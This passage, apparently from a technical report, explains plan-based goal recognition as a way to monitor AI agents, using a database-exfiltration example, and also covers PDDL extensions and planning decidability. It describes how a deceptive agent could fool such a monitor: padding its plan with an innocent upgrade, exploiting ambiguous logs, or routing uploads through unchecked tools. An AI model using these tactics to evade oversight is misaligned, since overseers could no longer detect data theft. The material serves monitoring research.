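The older approach compares the observed actions with a library of stored plans and picks the goal of the plan that matches best. Masters and Sardina (2019) write in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* that researchers looked for alternatives because such plans are hard to collect or write by hand. A library for the database might contain procedures for upgrading it and for moving data to another host, but a thief may not follow either of them.

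*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the plan library with a planner. Its method keeps a candidate goal only if one of the optimal plans for that goal contains the observed actions in the observed order. Other actions may come between them, so the log can have gaps.

Suppose the administrator considers two goals. Goal A is the ordinary upgrade, {running, new-version}, and goal B is to get the data out and restart the database, {running, copied-out}. The shortest plan for A has 4 steps, but the shortest one that includes copy-out has 5, so the method rejects A. It keeps B, whose shortest plan is stop, back-up, copy-out, start. The test is harsh because one unnecessary step is enough to rule out an agent's real goal.

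### The cost difference

A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced this yes-or-no test with probabilities. For each goal G and observation sequence O, they calculate

Δ = (cheapest cost of reaching G while complying with O) − (cheapest cost of reaching G while not complying with O)

The probability of the observations, if the agent is pursuing G, is then

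P(O|G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

The positive constant β sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to avoid extra cost. A goal's probability after the observations is called its *posterior*. Bayes' rule computes it by multiplying P(O|G) by the goal's prior probability and dividing by the sum of these products over all candidate goals.

An ordinary planner can find both costs after a small change to the action model. For the log above, `stop` also makes a new fact, `seen-1`, true. `back-up` makes `seen-2` true if `seen-1` already holds, and `copy-out` makes `seen-3` true if `seen-2` holds. The planner solves each candidate's problem twice, once with `(seen-3)` added to the goal and once with `(not (seen-3))` added.

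With β = 1 and equal priors, the results are:

| Goal | Cost when complying | Cost when not complying | P(O\|G) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: running, new-version | 5 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| B: running, copied-out | 4 | impossible | 1 | 0.79 |

No plan for B can avoid the three observed steps, so the cost of not complying counts as infinite and Δ is −∞.

Now suppose the administrator adds goal C, to upgrade the database and copy the data out ({running, new-version, copied-out}). Every plan for C must also include the three steps, so P(O|C) is 1 too. The posteriors become 0.12 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.44 for C.

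Changing the list of candidate goals has changed the answer, even though the log is the same. The probability that the agent wants the new version, which is the sum for A and C, has risen from 0.21 to 0.56. The probability that it wants the outside copy has risen from 0.79 to 0.88. A monitor looking for a particular harm should therefore add up the probabilities of all the goals that include it, instead of checking only the top candidate. If the agent's real goal isn't on the list, the method still divides the whole probability among the goals that are.

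The priors matter as much as the list. If 99 agents in 100 are doing ordinary upgrades and one is stealing data, the posterior for B in the two-goal example falls from 0.79 to about 0.04. A probability that low might still justify an alarm, but most such alarms would be false.

The evidence can also come too late. After stop and back-up, all three goals are equally probable, because every plan for any of them includes those two steps. Copy-out is the first step that helps tell the goals apart, and by then the data has left. A reviewer who has the whole plan in advance can run the method on it before the agent carries out any step.

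Otherwise, the company can change the system so that goals become distinguishable sooner. Masters and Sardina describe this approach, *goal recognition design*, which Keren, Gal and Karpas introduced in 2014. Researchers measure how many steps an agent can take along an optimal plan before its goal is clear, and try to reduce that number. The company could replace back-up with two actions, one for encrypted backups used in upgrades and one for readable backups used in export. If copy-out accepted only readable backups, the agent's choice of backup would reveal its goal before any data left.

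### Accuracy and speed

Ramírez and Geffner first tested the 2009 method on over 2,400 problems in four domains. In one domain, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of about 20 words. An average of 10.3 words remained possible when 10% of the agent's actions were visible, and 2.1 when half were visible. The exact calculation took about 20 minutes per problem, while a rough estimate took less than half a second and usually gave a similar list of possible goals.

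The 2010 experiments included a simulated hacker who might break into, vandalise or steal from up to 20 servers. With an optimal planner, the method always ranked the hacker's real goal first or tied for first among about 15 candidates. When 10% of the actions were visible, an average of 1.8 goals ranked first, and when half were visible, only one did. However, the hacker followed optimal plans, just as the method assumes.

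Calling a planner twice for every candidate goal is slow. In *A Fast Goal Recognition Technique based on Interaction Estimates*, E-Martín, R-Moreno and Smith instead estimated the costs from a plan graph, which records the facts and actions that could become possible at each step. When every action was visible, this took about one second on the word problems, compared with 705 seconds for the optimal planner, and both always ranked the right goal first.

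The estimates were less reliable when the log had gaps. With 30% of the actions visible, the right word was among the top candidates in only 13% of the problems. The optimal planner always included it, but only by leaving an average of 11 words tied for first place. The fast method was also slower than the optimal planner in a domain about carrying keys through a grid, taking 99 seconds compared with 41 when 30% of the actions were visible.

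### Ranking goals from the current position

For an agent moving around a map, the observer may not need a log at all. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, proved that it is enough to compare, for each goal,

(cost from the current position) − (cost from the start)

The goal with the lowest result is the most probable. The route so far has the same cost whichever goal the agent is pursuing, so it doesn't affect the ranking. An airport guard can therefore rank a passenger's likely gates from the passenger's entrance and current location, even if the passenger took a detour to buy a newspaper.

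The proof covers only navigation, but the calculation also works for the database log. After copy-out, the agent is two steps closer to goal A than at the start, and three steps closer to B and C. This gives the same ranking as before, and an administrator could work it out by inspecting the server once.

Masters and Sardina also simplified the cost difference by using the cost of the lowest-cost path overall in place of the cost of the lowest-cost path that doesn't comply with the observations. On maps of connected rooms, the original calculation took 4 to 12 times as long. The two versions differ only if every lowest-cost path to a goal includes the observations, which never happened in their randomly generated problems.

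But it does happen in the database, where preconditions force the agent to take certain steps. The simplified version gives B and C a P(O|G) of 0.5 instead of 1, so the posteriors become 0.21, 0.39 and 0.39. The ranking stays the same, but the evidence against the ordinary upgrade looks weaker.

### Gaps and errors in the log

*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) distinguishes missing observations from noisy ones, which include actions that might not belong to the agent's plan. In the database example, if the log omits copy-out, the three goals are equally probable. If it wrongly includes copy-out, an innocent agent appears to be stealing data. The 2010 method allows for missing actions but assumes that every logged action is correct. According to Masters and Sardina, Sohrabi and colleagues extended it in 2016 with weights for missing and noisy observations.

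A landmark-based recogniser finds the actions that every plan for a goal must include, then ranks goals by the share of those actions in the log. For the database log, the shares are 2 of 4 for A, 3 of 4 for B and 3 of 5 for C. The method is fast because it doesn't call a planner for each new log, but *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) reports that its accuracy falls substantially when the log doesn't contain the landmarks. The linear programs in that paper use more information about the plan, which helped with sparse and noisy logs. An earlier version, in *An LP-Based Approach for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi, Miotto and colleagues, 2019), is guaranteed to select the real goal when the log is complete, even if the agent's plan was not optimal. It also estimates how many observations are missing.

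### Agents that waste steps

The cost-difference formula assumes that agents prefer lower-cost plans. As an approximation, it compares only the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of a goal with four plans tied for the lowest cost, only one of which fits the observations. The formula gives the observations a probability of one half, although one quarter would be more reasonable.

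Language models often take unnecessary steps, as they did in the sliding-puzzle tests. A wasted step that serves none of the candidate goals has little effect on the ranking, because it lengthens the plans for all of them. A wasted step is more misleading when it happens to serve a goal the agent isn't pursuing. For example, an agent that copies the backup to an outside host out of misplaced caution leaves the same log as one that is stealing the data.

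An observer who expects a careless agent can choose a lower β. With β = 0.1, the posterior for A in the two-goal example rises from 0.21 to 0.32. Lowering β makes false accusations less likely but also makes a real thief harder to detect.

A false statement in the action model can also hide a goal. If someone adds `copied-out` to the preconditions of `upgrade`, goal A also requires the three observed steps, and goals A and B become equally probable.

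### Agents that hide their goals

An agent may know about the observer and try to mislead it. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) calls this *obstructed recognition*, as opposed to *keyhole recognition*, where the agent doesn't know that anyone is watching.

Suppose an agent wants only the data, which is goal B. It can make itself look innocent by doing the upgrade first, at the cost of one extra step. With the same formula and equal priors for A and B, the posteriors change as follows:

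| Latest action in the log | A: ordinary upgrade | B: data taken out |
|---|---|---|
| back-up | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| upgrade | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| copy-out | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| start | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Just before the theft, the ordinary upgrade looks almost four times as probable as the real goal. Even after the theft, the two goals are tied, because each leaves one step unexplained. Adding goal C would explain both steps, but C isn't the agent's goal.

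Researchers have studied how to produce such plans deliberately. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes deceptive planning as goal recognition in reverse. It cites a definition by Masters and Sardina, under which a step is deceptive if, after it, the real goal is no more probable than some other goal. Every path on a map has a last deceptive point, close enough to the destination that further deception is no longer worthwhile and the agent should head straight there.

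*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) defines a *k-ambiguous plan*, which is meant to keep the observations consistent with several goals, including the real one and decoys. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) explains that cost-based recognisers can't rank the goals accurately in this setting, because the agent need not follow an optimal plan and different actions may look the same to the observer. For example, if a monitor records both back-up and copy-out only as "large file copied", the agent can hide the theft among ordinary backups. Recording the destination of each copy would remove that ambiguity. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study a harder problem for the deceiver, in which the observer can learn over repeated encounters.

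The same methods can help an honest agent make its purpose clear. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses planning-based goal recognition to look for plans that observers can interpret more easily. But an agent that chooses its own plan can also choose a misleading one, so a reviewer still needs the constraint that forbids `copied-out`.

### Language models as observers

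Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can recognise goals without special training. Each model received the PDDL files, the candidate goals and some of an agent's actions, and had to score every candidate. An answer counted as correct if the real goal was among those with the highest score. The table gives the share of correct answers across four domains:

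| Recogniser | 10% of actions visible | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark-based method | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS's lead when few actions were visible is partly due to hedging. It returned an average of 4.9 goals, compared with 1.3 for the landmark-based method. GPT-4o did no better with the complete plan than with a tenth of it. Qwen often returned no answer.

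The prompt put the scores before the explanation, so the models couldn't write out any reasoning in their answer before scoring. Their explanations were also unreliable. GPT-4o once wrote that none of the candidates mentioned a certain block, although several did. A reviewer who uses a language model as a monitor should therefore check its explanation against the log.

Language models might also help list the candidate goals. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) presents a system in which a language model proposes hypotheses about an agent's preferences and estimates how likely each action would be under them. One of its studies used ten paths taken by simulated agents choosing between restaurants. Such a system might propose goal C when an administrator had listed only A and B, but the restaurant study doesn't show that it would find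 a harmful goal in a server log.

Work closer to language-model agents has mostly concerned what the user wants. *IntentMiner* (2025) infers a user's intent from the tools an agent calls, their inputs and their results, and treats this as a threat to privacy. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) uses PDDL problems to test whether language models can work out a user's true goal. Gusmão and colleagues used plans from an existing benchmark, not the actions of language-model agents. None of these experiments tests whether a recogniser can find a goal that a language-model agent is hiding from its user. Such a test would need logs from agents with known goals, including some that try to hide them and some honest ones that sometimes waste steps.

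## Which tasks cannot be written in these languages?

Goal recognition and all the earlier checks need an action model, and for some tasks nobody can write a good one. Sometimes the notation is too limited, for example when the task depends on chance. A richer notation can solve that problem, but there may then be no reliable way to prove that a task has no plan. Even with a rich enough notation, people may not know what to write.

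### What classical PDDL leaves out

Researchers have extended PDDL, or designed related languages, to relax the assumptions of classical planning:

| Classical assumption | Extension | Example | Extra work for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions take no time, and facts are only true or false | PDDL2.1 | a backup takes 30 minutes and fills 40 GB | calculate quantities and check overlapping actions |
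| Only the plan's actions change anything | PDDL+ | log files fill the disk, and the database crashes when it is full | look for events between the steps |
| An action always has the same effects | PPDDL (Probabilistic PDDL) | one backup in 100 is corrupt | decide how probable success has to be |
| Nothing outside the plan happens by chance | RDDL (Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language) | any of fifty databases may crash in any minute | estimate probabilities, often from simulated runs |
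| The initial state is fully known | contingent planning | open last night's backup, and make a new one if it is corrupt | check every branch of the plan |
| The list of objects never changes | object creation | every backup creates a new file | keep track of objects that the problem file doesn't list |

Fox and Long numbered their extensions from level 1, which is plain STRIPS, to level 5, which adds processes and events. The 2002 competition used only the first three levels because planners couldn't yet handle the others. In PDDL2.1, an action can require `(>= (free-space ?disk) (size ?d))`, but it can't take a number as a parameter. Many planners list every possible version of an action before they search, and numeric parameters could make that list infinite. An author therefore can't write a backup action that takes the number of days to keep the backup as a numeric parameter, but can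 declare 7, 30 and 90 days as three objects.

An author can also simplify a task to fit a weaker language, but this can change the answer. Howey and Long show this with their generator, which burns fuel steadily and needs refilling while it runs. If the model subtracts all the fuel at the end of the run, the generator counts as full throughout, so it cannot be refilled while it runs. A more cautious simplification keeps the steady burning but treats each spare tank as emptying all at once. This gives a safe plan, but the first refill cannot happen until 25 time units after the start, although 6.25 would have been enough. On a tighter schedule, a planner using this model could report that no plan exists when there are many.

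With chance, "valid" is no longer a yes-or-no verdict. In PPDDL, the effect of back-up might be:

```
:effect (probabilistic 0.99 (backed-up) 0.01 (corrupt-file))
```

If one upgrade in ten also fails, the four-step plan succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. People have to supply the two failure rates and decide whether 89% is enough. With sensing, a plan becomes a tree, and each yes-or-no test can double the number of branches. A plan with ten tests in a row may have 1,024 branches to check.

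### Objects that do not exist yet

*Planning with Object Creation* (Corrêa, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) describes the owner of a delivery company who wants a planner to work out how many trucks to buy. In PDDL, he has to declare the trucks before the planner starts. If he declares 10, he may miss the best plan, but if he declares 1,000, the planner takes months to find that he needs 11.

Their extension lets an action create an object. For backups, an author could write:

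```
(:action back-up
  :parameters (?d)
  :precondition (stopped ?d)
  :effect (:new (?f) (backup-of ?f ?d)))
```

Each backup is now a separate file, so the model can distinguish Monday's from Tuesday's, which the single fact `backed-up` can't do. Another keyword, `:remove`, deletes an object and every fact that mentions it. Without these keywords, the author has to declare enough possible files in advance and add a fact that marks which ones the plan has already used, and a reviewer has to read this bookkeeping too. The extended planner also performed better on models with object creation than on equivalent models with the bookkeeping.

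However, there is no longer a limit on the number of states. Corrêa, De Giacomo and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always determine whether such a task has a plan. Their proof encodes a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as a task that creates a new object whenever the machine needs another memory cell. If a plan exists, a planner can still find it by trying shorter plans before longer ones. If none exists, the search may never end. An algorithm can still always determine whether there is a plan of at most a given length.

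*Delete-Free Planning with Object Creation is Undecidable* (Corrêa, 2025) shows that planning with object creation remains undecidable even if actions never make a fact false. This affects the many heuristics that estimate how far a state is from the goal by ignoring everything that actions make false. Ignoring those effects usually gives a much easier task, but with object creation the simplified task can be undecidable too. Corrêa suggests treating all objects created by the same action as interchangeable, which keeps their number finite and still gives an estimate.

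Validating a given plan remains straightforward, since a finite plan creates a finite number of objects. Some impossibility proofs also remain easy. For example, the proof that no data can leave without copy-out still holds no matter how many backup files exist. The undecidability result means only that no program can find such a proof for every unsolvable task.

### How hard it is to find out whether a plan exists

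Planning is hard even without these extensions. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for STRIPS tasks without variables. A program can decide this using memory polynomial in the size of the task, but no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

Bylander's procedure saves memory by repeatedly cutting the problem in half. The database has 64 possible states, and a shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so it has at most 63 steps. The program picks a state as the halfway point, then checks whether the initial state can lead there within 32 steps and whether the goal can be reached from there within 31. It divides each half in the same way until only single steps remain, which takes at most six levels of division. The program therefore needs to store only a few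 states at a time, but it may have to try every state as each halfway point.

Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if each action is limited to at most two preconditions and two effects. It takes only polynomial time if each action changes a single fact and no precondition requires a fact to be false. The database model doesn't qualify because its stop and start actions each change two facts. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exact complexity is still unknown for actions with one precondition and one effect. These are worst-case results, and planners solve many large tasks quickly.

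With numbers, a planner may never reach an answer. Helal and Lakemeyer (2025), in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*, study tasks in which each action adds fixed whole numbers to some variables and preconditions are linear comparisons, such as "free space is at least 40". The boundary is surprisingly low:

| Numeric variables | True-or-false facts | Can a program always decide whether a plan exists? |
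|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | no |
| 3 | 0 | no |

Helal and Lakemeyer proved the result in the second row. They credit the original undecidability result to Malte Helmert, who showed in 2002 that numeric planning can imitate a simple kind of computer program. The numeric variables serve as the program's memory, and the true-or-false facts record which instruction comes next. Two numeric variables are enough memory to compute anything a computer can. *Planning over Integers* reduced the number of facts needed to one. It also expresses the Collatz conjecture as planning. This unproven conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one.

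An author can often avoid this problem by setting limits. If free space is a whole number of gigabytes between 0 and 500, the number of states is finite and a program can in principle examine them all. Limiting the number of steps helps in other cases. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves that planning is undecidable when an agent has only probabilistic information about the state and can act for an unlimited time.

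### When a new feature adds expressive power

A feature of a planning language may let people describe new kinds of task, or it may only shorten descriptions they could already write. The computational difficulty of planning doesn't show which. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (Nebel, 2000) compares languages ranging from basic STRIPS to one with conditional effects, incomplete states and arbitrary logical formulas, and deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for all of them.

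Nebel therefore asks whether a translator could turn every action model in the richer language into one in the simpler language. The translation has to meet these requirements:

1. The translated task has a plan exactly when the original does.
2. The translator converts the actions without seeing the initial state or the goal, and it converts those two fact by fact.
3. The translated action model is at most polynomially larger than the original.

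Without the second requirement, the translator could solve the task itself and output a trivial task with the same answer. Nebel sets no limit on how long the translator may take to convert the actions, so a negative result holds however long it runs. He then compares the lengths of the plans before and after translation.

By this test, preconditions that require a fact to be false are only a convenience. A translator can replace `(not (clients-connected))` with a new fact, `no-clients`, and make every action that changes one fact also change the other, without changing the length of the plans.

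A translator can remove conditional effects, but the action model or the plans may become much larger. Suppose stopping the database cancels a report if one is running and pauses the replica if there is one. *Principles of AI Planning* (Helmert and Nebel, 2007), a set of lecture slides, shows the obvious translation, which writes a separate action for each combination of conditions. Two conditions give four actions, and ten give 1,024. Nebel proved that no translator can avoid such growth in general if the plans may grow only linearly. If the plans may grow polynomially, the action model can stay small. For example, the stop action could become a series of bookkeeping steps that handle one condition each.

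A reviewer of the translated version therefore has to read either far more actions or much longer plans. It is better to validate the plan against the original model with a validator that supports conditional effects, which also removes the need to trust the translator.

### Preconditions and effects that nobody listed

The upgrade action has three preconditions, but in practice it also needs enough disk space, a valid licence, a compatible operating system and a working power supply, and it may fail if someone else is upgrading the same database. Nobody can list every such condition, which is known as the *qualification problem*.

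Longer lists also make more work, because every problem file must then include facts such as `(power-working)`. Writing `(not (power-failed))` avoids this but, as with the connected clients, the condition then holds even when nobody has checked the power.

The *ramification problem* concerns the indirect effects of actions. Stopping the database might interrupt payments, leave the website showing an error page and make the monitoring system call an engineer at night. An author can add general rules from which a program works out such effects, but the rules may allow more than one result. To adapt an abstract example from Bylander, suppose the company has a rule that visitors always get an answer from the main database, the replica or an error page. If an action stops the main database, the rule implies that one of the other two takes over, but not which. Bylander avoids the ambiguity by ranking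 the facts in order of preference, but someone then has to choose a ranking that matches what the servers really do.

A missing effect is more dangerous than a missing precondition. A missing precondition usually shows up when the step fails. It also doesn't undermine a proof that a harmful state is unreachable, as long as a failed step changes nothing, because the model then permits more than the real system does. With a missing effect, the plan can reach its goal while doing harm that nobody notices, and a proof that the harm is impossible may be wrong. A reviewer with limited time should therefore check the effects first.

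### The cost of maintaining a model

Few studies measure how much work it takes to build and maintain an action model. The accounts of Beagle 2 and Soteria describe the initial work but not the maintenance.

If the next version of the database software also rebuilds the search index during an upgrade, someone has to notice the change, add the effect to the action model, rerun the test plans and check which certificates still hold. A company that upgrades fifty databases every month can use that one correction for 600 upgrades a year. But when a job will happen only once, writing a model may take longer than having two experts read the plan.

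### An open-ended task

Now suppose a manager tells an agent, "Find out why customers are leaving and fix it." An author could write this goal:

```
(:goal (and (cause-known) (customers-staying)))
```

The action model might contain the actions investigate, which makes cause-known true, and fix, which needs cause-known and makes customers-staying true. The planner returns the plan "investigate, fix". A validator accepts it, both steps are perfectly justified, and the planner can certify that no shorter plan exists. But the manager has learned nothing, because the plan leaves out how to investigate and fix the problem, which is the difficult part.

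Adding detail doesn't solve the problem. The goal needs a test, such as fewer than 2% of customers cancelling each month, but the agent could pass that test by hiding the cancel button. The author also can't list the possible causes of cancellation as objects, because finding them is the task. If the language allows object creation, an interview could add an object for a new cause, but the model still wouldn't specify what the cause was or how to remove it. The agent may also need actions that nobody thought to include, such as correcting addresses if the interviews reveal that invoices are going to old ones.

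Parts of the task can still go into a formal model:

| Part of the task | What an author can write |
|---|---|
| Read customer records | which records the agent may open, and a fact for each one it has opened |
| Survey customers | a rule that nobody receives more than one email |
| Spend money | a budget that each action reduces |
| Change prices or close accounts | a precondition that a named manager has approved the change |
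| Explain why customers leave | only that a person has accepted an explanation |
| Confirm that the remedy worked | only a measure and a date that someone chose in advance |

The parts that an author can write well are mostly permissions and limits. The explanation and the remedy need human judgement.

### Formalising only the risky actions

A company could therefore let the agent investigate freely and formally check only the actions that could do serious harm, such as emailing customers, changing prices or copying data to another host. This needs a much smaller action model, and a monitor can check each risky action as it happens, without a complete plan.

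The approach works only if the agent has no other way to cause the same effects. If an unchecked tool for making charts can also upload files, the rule against copying data out won't stop the upload. The company can reduce this risk by removing permissions from the unchecked tools, so that the uploads it wants to control require a checked action. Harm from a combination of harmless-looking steps is harder to prevent. An agent might read customer records one at a time, without any single request looking suspicious, and then put them all in its final report.

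### Models that grow during the work

Another response is to extend the model when it is incomplete. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) describes a robot that begins with a partial map and a PDDL action model. When it can't reach a goal, it proposes what might be missing, such as an object's location, an unknown property or an effect that the model omits. The planner treats each proposal as uncertain and looks for actions that make progress toward the goal while testing the proposal. A vision-language model, which interprets images, confirms or rejects the proposal, and the robot updates its model and plans again.

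*SCOPE* (2026) also lets an agent choose between exploring and planning. It builds a symbolic description from images and the task, then adds objects and properties as the agent finds them. In both systems, a plan is valid only for the current version of the model, so a reviewer needs to know which version the validator used and which facts in it the agent had only guessed.

*EvoPlan* (2026) tests how much a flexible vocabulary can help on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator in which the agent must explore to find the objects it needs. In one version of the test, 75 of the tasks involved heating, cleaning or cooling something, and the action model had no predicates for these goals.

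| System | Goals match the action model's vocabulary | Some goals don't match |
|---|---|---|
| EvoPlan with Qwen3-32B | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| NL-PDDL, an earlier system | 94% | 91% |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | – | 44.0% |

Fast Downward solved all 59 tasks whose goals it could express and none of the other 75. EvoPlan failed on only two tasks in either version, which is good evidence that a missing word in the action model need not stop an agent. But the simulator has a fixed test for whether an apple is hot, and nobody has one for why customers leave. The success rate also doesn't show whether the system would record a harmful side effect that its goal doesn't mention.

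Letting a language model fill the gaps can also weaken a check. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents, one of which looks for facts whose absence from the initial state stops the planner from finding a solution. It adds those it considers logically necessary. As with repair from error reports, the agent might add `(backed-up)` when the backup disk has failed. Another agent makes predicates apply to broader types of object. It is told not to broaden them too far, but a mistake could turn permission to delete test databases into permission to delete any database.

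The goal can change too. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) prompts a model to write a minimal PDDL problem and extend it as new observations arrive, and also lets it choose a "tangible subgoal". This is a sensible way to start when the goal is unclear. For the departing customers, the subgoal might be to send a survey. A validator could then approve a plan that sends the survey and stops, so the report to the manager should state which goal the validator checked.

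A company can accept such proposals and still control the model. The agent can test a proposed fact before the planner relies on it, for example by opening the backup file. A person can approve new actions and broader permissions. Whoever proposes a new action should also have to state whether the action can change each fact in a safety rule, because otherwise any effect left out of the description would be treated as no effect.

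Existing certificates may then need little extra checking. If the company has a proof that no data can leave and the agent proposes the action for correcting invoice addresses, the checker only has to test whether the new action can make `copied-out` true. If it can't, the old proof also covers the larger model.
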